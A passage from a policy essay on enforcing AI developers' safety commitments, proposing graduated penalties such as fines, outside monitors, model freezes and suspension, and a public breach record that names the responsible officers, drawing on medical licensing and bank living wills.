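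A threat of suspension deters a developer only if the developer believes the regulator would carry it out. The threat is harder to believe than a threat to suspend one doctor, because so many hospitals, banks and government offices would lose a system they rely on. A developer can protect itself from suspension by signing up more such customers, and its competitors might not have enough computing power to take them all on.

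Regulators had a similar problem with large banks in the 2008 financial crisis, and now require them to write "living wills", plans for closing down without a public rescue. An AI regulator could require developers to keep a tested plan for moving essential customers to another supplier. This would make the threat of suspension more believable, though suspension would still be drastic.

Most breaches call for something milder. The regulator could publish a scale of penalties like the following, with the details open to argument.

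| Breach | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| First late report | Public notice with a short deadline | The company publishes the report |
| Report still missing after the deadline | A daily fine based on turnover | The company publishes the report |
| Release before promised tests | A fine larger than the estimated gain, and an outside monitor | The monitor confirms that the tests are complete and new procedures work |
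| Second serious breach, or breach of the monitor's conditions | A freeze on new models and new government contracts | An independent auditor repeats the tests |
| Deliberate concealment | A freeze, and a ban on the responsible officer approving releases | A tribunal lifts the ban |
| Continuing severe danger | Suspension of the affected model, and of the company if that fails | A tribunal decides that the danger has passed |

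The freeze on new models is probably the most useful of these, because it hurts a leading developer badly without causing the disruption to existing customers that makes suspension so unlikely. Many of Washington's repeat offenders had simply not complied with the first order, and the monitor addresses that problem.

A published scale also makes it harder to treat a favoured company gently. *An Empirically Based Structured Sanctioning System* describes worksheets and a grid that show health boards how earlier boards punished similar offences. This helps make penalties consistent, but if the earlier penalties were too lenient, boards that follow the grid will repeat the leniency. There are hardly any past AI cases to copy, so the regulator would have to decide what each kind of breach deserves before it knows which company will be the first to commit one.

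### A record that follows the developer

The scale only works if the regulator knows about earlier breaches, including those that ended in a private warning. Private warnings are reasonable for small mistakes, and companies may admit more if they can expect one. But each warning should stay on file and count against the company next time, so that a repeat breach isn't treated as a first one. The regulator should also publish how many private warnings it issues.

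Final decisions should be public. The argument that publicity may lead surgeons to avoid difficult patients has no close equivalent for AI developers, and a company has a weaker claim to privacy than a person. Each entry should state the commitment, the breach, the dates, the penalty and whether the company reported itself, so that readers can give credit for candour. It can leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Government departments should have to check the record before buying a model, as hospitals must query the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) before appointing a doctor. Publishing a record does not guarantee that anyone will read it, and some medical boards never looked up a name in the NPDB.

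AI developers could also have a version of the corporate shield, in which a breach is recorded under the company's name but not the names of the people responsible. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including two of its founders, and Inflection continued as a much smaller company. Inflection had signed the White House commitments the previous year. If it had broken one of them, customers would have learned little from an entry under its name alone about where the people responsible now worked. The record should therefore name both the company and the officer who approved the model's release, and any business that takes over the model should inherit the entry and its conditions.
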